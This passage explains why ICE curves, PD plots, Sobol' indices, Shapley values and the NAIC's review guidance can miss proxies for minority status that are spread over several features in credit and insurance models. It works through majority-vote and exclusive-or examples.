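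On one dataset, heatmaps revealed the classifier's reliance on the hidden signal with a score of 98.7% to 100%. Scores were nearly as high on images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unaffected class, where the heatmaps showed nothing a person would obviously recognise as a warning. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the signal that people were unlikely to notice.

This only partly contradicts Adebayo and colleagues, because the classifier had already seen explanations from 70 models that relied on the same signal. An auditor who had 70 models known to use a proxy wouldn't need to search for it. The result is a reason to build better tools for reading explanations, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a proxy they have never encountered.

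### From pixels to named features

Neither study tested ICE curves, and some of the problems they found are specific to the methods they tested or to images. A heatmap can highlight a tag that has no effect on the model's output, but an ICE curve can't produce that kind of false positive because it stays flat unless the output changes with the feature. It can still mislead an auditor who takes any change in the curve as evidence of proxy use.

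The check that Adebayo and colleagues used to classify their models also resembles an ICE curve, because they changed one thing about an image, left the rest alone and looked for a change in the prediction. This worked well because they knew what to change. Nobody has a complete list of the signals an image might contain, but a lender's data has a fixed list of columns, and an auditor can vary every one. If the proxy is a single column, ICE curves would probably do better than the poor results for images suggest.

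If the proxy is spread over several columns, the blur is a closer comparison, because it affects many pixels and no single pixel reveals it. Suppose that district, school and language each match minority status 95% of the time, and we apply the same check to the majority vote. Setting all three to 1 leads to a refusal for every applicant the lender had approved, but setting only district to 1 leads to a refusal for 9.5% of them. That is below the 10% limit, so the model would pass as normal if we checked the columns one at a time.

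Software could suggest which features to change together, but this is difficult for images too. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each one as a possible concept. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Even if a feature's curve is not flat, the auditor still has to recognise the feature as a proxy, and most features in a useful credit model will have such curves. Someone who sees the model respond to length of credit history may not realise that credit history can stand in for age, and confirming this requires data on how the protected attribute is distributed.

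### Half a million curves

Suppose a model has 50 features, and the auditor tests 20 values of each on 10,000 applicants. This produces 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 curves and requires 10 million predictions. A model that makes 10,000 predictions a second would finish in about 17 minutes, but a person who spent two seconds on each curve would need 278 hours, or about seven working weeks. These figures cover only single features, and testing pairs and triples would take far longer.

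In practice, people rarely read every curve. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the curves for their 5,000 wines, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against ICE plots for large numbers of cases. An auditor therefore needs a way to choose which plots and curves to examine.

### Summaries of the curves and Sobol' indices

The auditor can rank the features with the ICE-based importance measure from Palar and colleagues. The measure, μ, is the average standard deviation along a feature's curves, and σ is how much that standard deviation varies from case to case. With 50 features and 10,000 cases, the auditor can start with two numbers per feature, or 100 in total, instead of 500,000 curves.

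These numbers are closely related to Sobol' indices, which sensitivity analysts use to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. A feature's first-order index is the share of the variance that it explains on its own. Its total index also includes all its interactions. If the features are independent and V is the variance of the predictions, then

first-order index = (standard deviation of the PD plot)² / V

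total index = (μ² + σ²) / V

The second formula holds because the total index uses the average of the squared standard deviations, and the average of a set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The formula that Goldstein and colleagues simulated, 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1(X3 ≥ 0), gives these exact values when we leave out the noise:

| Feature | First-order index | Total index | μ | σ |
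|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.998 | 2.89 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.998 | 2.50 | 1.44 |

X2 and X3 have the same total index, but X2 has a larger μ. Squaring gives extra weight to the cases where X3 has a large effect, which makes up for the cases where it has little. Palar and colleagues note that the two measures can rank features differently. They recommend standard deviations for interpretation, because these have the same units as the prediction, and variances for dividing up the total.

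They also calculate the correlation between each ICE curve and the PD plot. If these correlations vary widely, the feature has different or even opposite effects in different cases. The correlation means little when the PD plot is almost flat, so they ignore it if the PD importance is less than 0.5% of μ.

Ranking features by μ can still miss rare effects. Suppose a feature matters for only 10 of the 10,000 applicants, and the standard deviation along each of their curves is 0.3. Then μ is only 0.0003, which would probably put the feature near the bottom of the list. But σ is about 0.0095, more than 30 times as large, which indicates that the effect is concentrated in a few people. An auditor should therefore check both μ and the ratio of σ to μ.

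For the majority vote of three perfect copies, μ and σ are both 0 if the curves start from real applicants. Palar and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent. If an auditor drew each feature independently, half of the district curves would move, so μ and σ would both be 0.25 and the total index would be 0.5. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell from these numbers which features interact, so Palar and colleagues suggest colouring the curves by another feature or calculating indices for pairs.

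### Picking the real plot out of twenty

Someone who looks at many plots will eventually see a striking pattern that arose by chance. Goldstein and colleagues guard against this with a visual test that works like a police line-up:

1. Fit an additive model to the real outcomes, with one part for the chosen feature and another for all the remaining features.
2. Draw at random from this model's errors and add them to its predictions. The resulting artificial outcomes contain no real interaction with the chosen feature.
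3. Train the original type of model on the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 19 such plots, and insert the real plot among them at random.
5. Ask a viewer to find the plot that looks different.

If the chosen feature doesn't interact with the others, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. A correct choice is therefore evidence of an interaction at the 5% significance level. The viewer doesn't need to know what pattern to expect, which is useful when the auditor doesn't suspect a particular proxy.

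Goldstein and colleagues found the real plot for the depression trial easy to identify. For pH in the wine data, they thought viewers could easily confuse the real plot with an artificial one, so the evidence for an interaction was modest. The wine example is a useful warning because its ICE plot had looked convincing when they showed it alone.

Testing 50 features this way would require 950 retrained models and 1,000 plots. Even if no feature interacted with any other, a viewer would pick the real plot by chance for about 2.5 features on average. To keep the chance of any false discovery below 5%, each feature would need a line-up of 1,000 plots, or 50,000 plots in total. Testing only a few features that already look suspicious is more realistic. The auditor would also need the training data and the lender's training method.

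Another problem is that the test checks for interactions in the process that produced the outcomes, while interactions in the lender's model matter most in an audit. The test also wouldn't expose the majority vote. If past defaults coincided exactly with minority status, an additive model could predict them perfectly from district alone, which would leave no errors to draw from. The artificial outcomes would then equal the real ones, and all 20 plots would look the same if training always produced the same model.

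### What insurance regulators ask for

US state regulators review the models that insurers use to price car and home insurance. *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), lists information for regulators to request about models built from decision trees. It ranks each item from level 1, which a regulator needs to begin a review, to level 4, which is for serious concerns that remain unresolved. The list is guidance, and not every item applies to every filing.

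At level 1, NAIC recommends at least one plot for every variable in the model. It accepts PD plots, ALE plots or Shapley plots, and doesn't mention ICE curves. The insurer should explain why each relationship is reasonable, and the regulator should look harder at any variable that has no rational explanation. NAIC also warns that PD calculations assume independence between the variables.

The choice of plot matters a lot when several features act together as a proxy. Suppose an insurer's model uses the features from the earlier examples, and an output of 1 now means a higher price. The table compares the majority vote of three perfect copies with the exclusive-or model, in which district and school reveal minority status only when combined.

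| Plot for district | Majority vote | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| PD or ALE | Flat | Flat |
| ICE | Flat for everyone | Moves for everyone |
| Shapley | Up or down by 1/6 | Up or down by 1/4 |

Shapley values reveal the vote because they average over the orders in which the features could be added to the calculation. For a customer who pays the higher price, the average prediction starts at 0.5. Adding district second raises it to 1, because two of the three votes decide the result. Adding it first or last changes nothing. District is second in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6. An insurer could therefore meet the request with PD or ALE plots that show three flat lines, whereas Shapley plots would show that all three features matter.

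Other items on the list would be of limited help. NAIC asks for variable importance at level 1, but permutation importance would be zero for all three perfect copies, because shuffling one doesn't change the majority. NAIC does caution that a variable may have low importance because it is highly correlated with others. A correlation matrix would show this, but it is a level 3 item, which regulators request only if they have unresolved concerns. The matrix would reveal the three copies, but not the exclusive-or pair. It also covers only the model's own variables, so it wouldn't show how they relate to minority status.

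At level 2, NAIC suggests comparing average predictions with average outcomes for variables of interest, including possible proxies for a protected class. This checks accuracy, so a model that charged minority customers more could pass if they had made more claims in the past. At level 3, regulators can ask whether the insurer tested how the price responds to a small change in a single risk characteristic. Such a test again leaves out changes to several characteristics at once.

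NAIC already recommends, as a level 1 item, documentation complete enough to reproduce the rate for any possible customer, such as a full set of tree diagrams. With that, a regulator could calculate ICE curves, change several features together or compute Shapley values without the insurer's help. The guidance therefore gives regulators enough access to find a joint proxy, but they could easily miss one if they ran only the checks it suggests.

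Time and expertise also limit what regulators can do. Three NAIC specialists, Kloese, Yu and Perez (2024), point out in *Non-GLM Model Documentation* that a model may contain hundreds or thousands of trees. They suggest checking a few sample customers against the documentation, but say that auditing every prediction for an insurer's whole business would be extremely difficult. States can ask the NAIC for a technical review of a rate model under an arrangement first drafted in 2019 (NAIC, 2025).

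### How clinical researchers learn to read the curves

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* is a primer by biostatisticians and a physician, not official guidance, but it gives more direct instructions for ICE plots than NAIC does. It tells readers to treat crossing or diverging lines as a sign of interactions, and parallel lines as a sign of no major ones. Its example is a random forest that predicts heart disease from 11 features. When the researchers varied a measurement from the exercise electrocardiogram, the predicted risk rose steadily for some patients but followed a U shape for others.

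The rule about parallel lines fails for the majority vote. All the curves are flat and therefore parallel, so a reader who followed the rule would conclude that the features don't interact. The primer does warn that ICE plots struggle to display interactions among many features. It also recommends staying within the range of the observed data, which is sensible for medical conclusions but would discourage an auditor from testing the unusual combinations that could reveal the vote.

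The primer's broader advice to use several methods and look more closely wherever they disagree is more useful here. An analyst who compared the flat ICE curves for district, school and language with their Shapley values of 1/6 would see such a disagreement and have a reason to change the three features together. The analyst could find this group without suspecting it in advance, but would still need data on minority status to discover what the features have in common.
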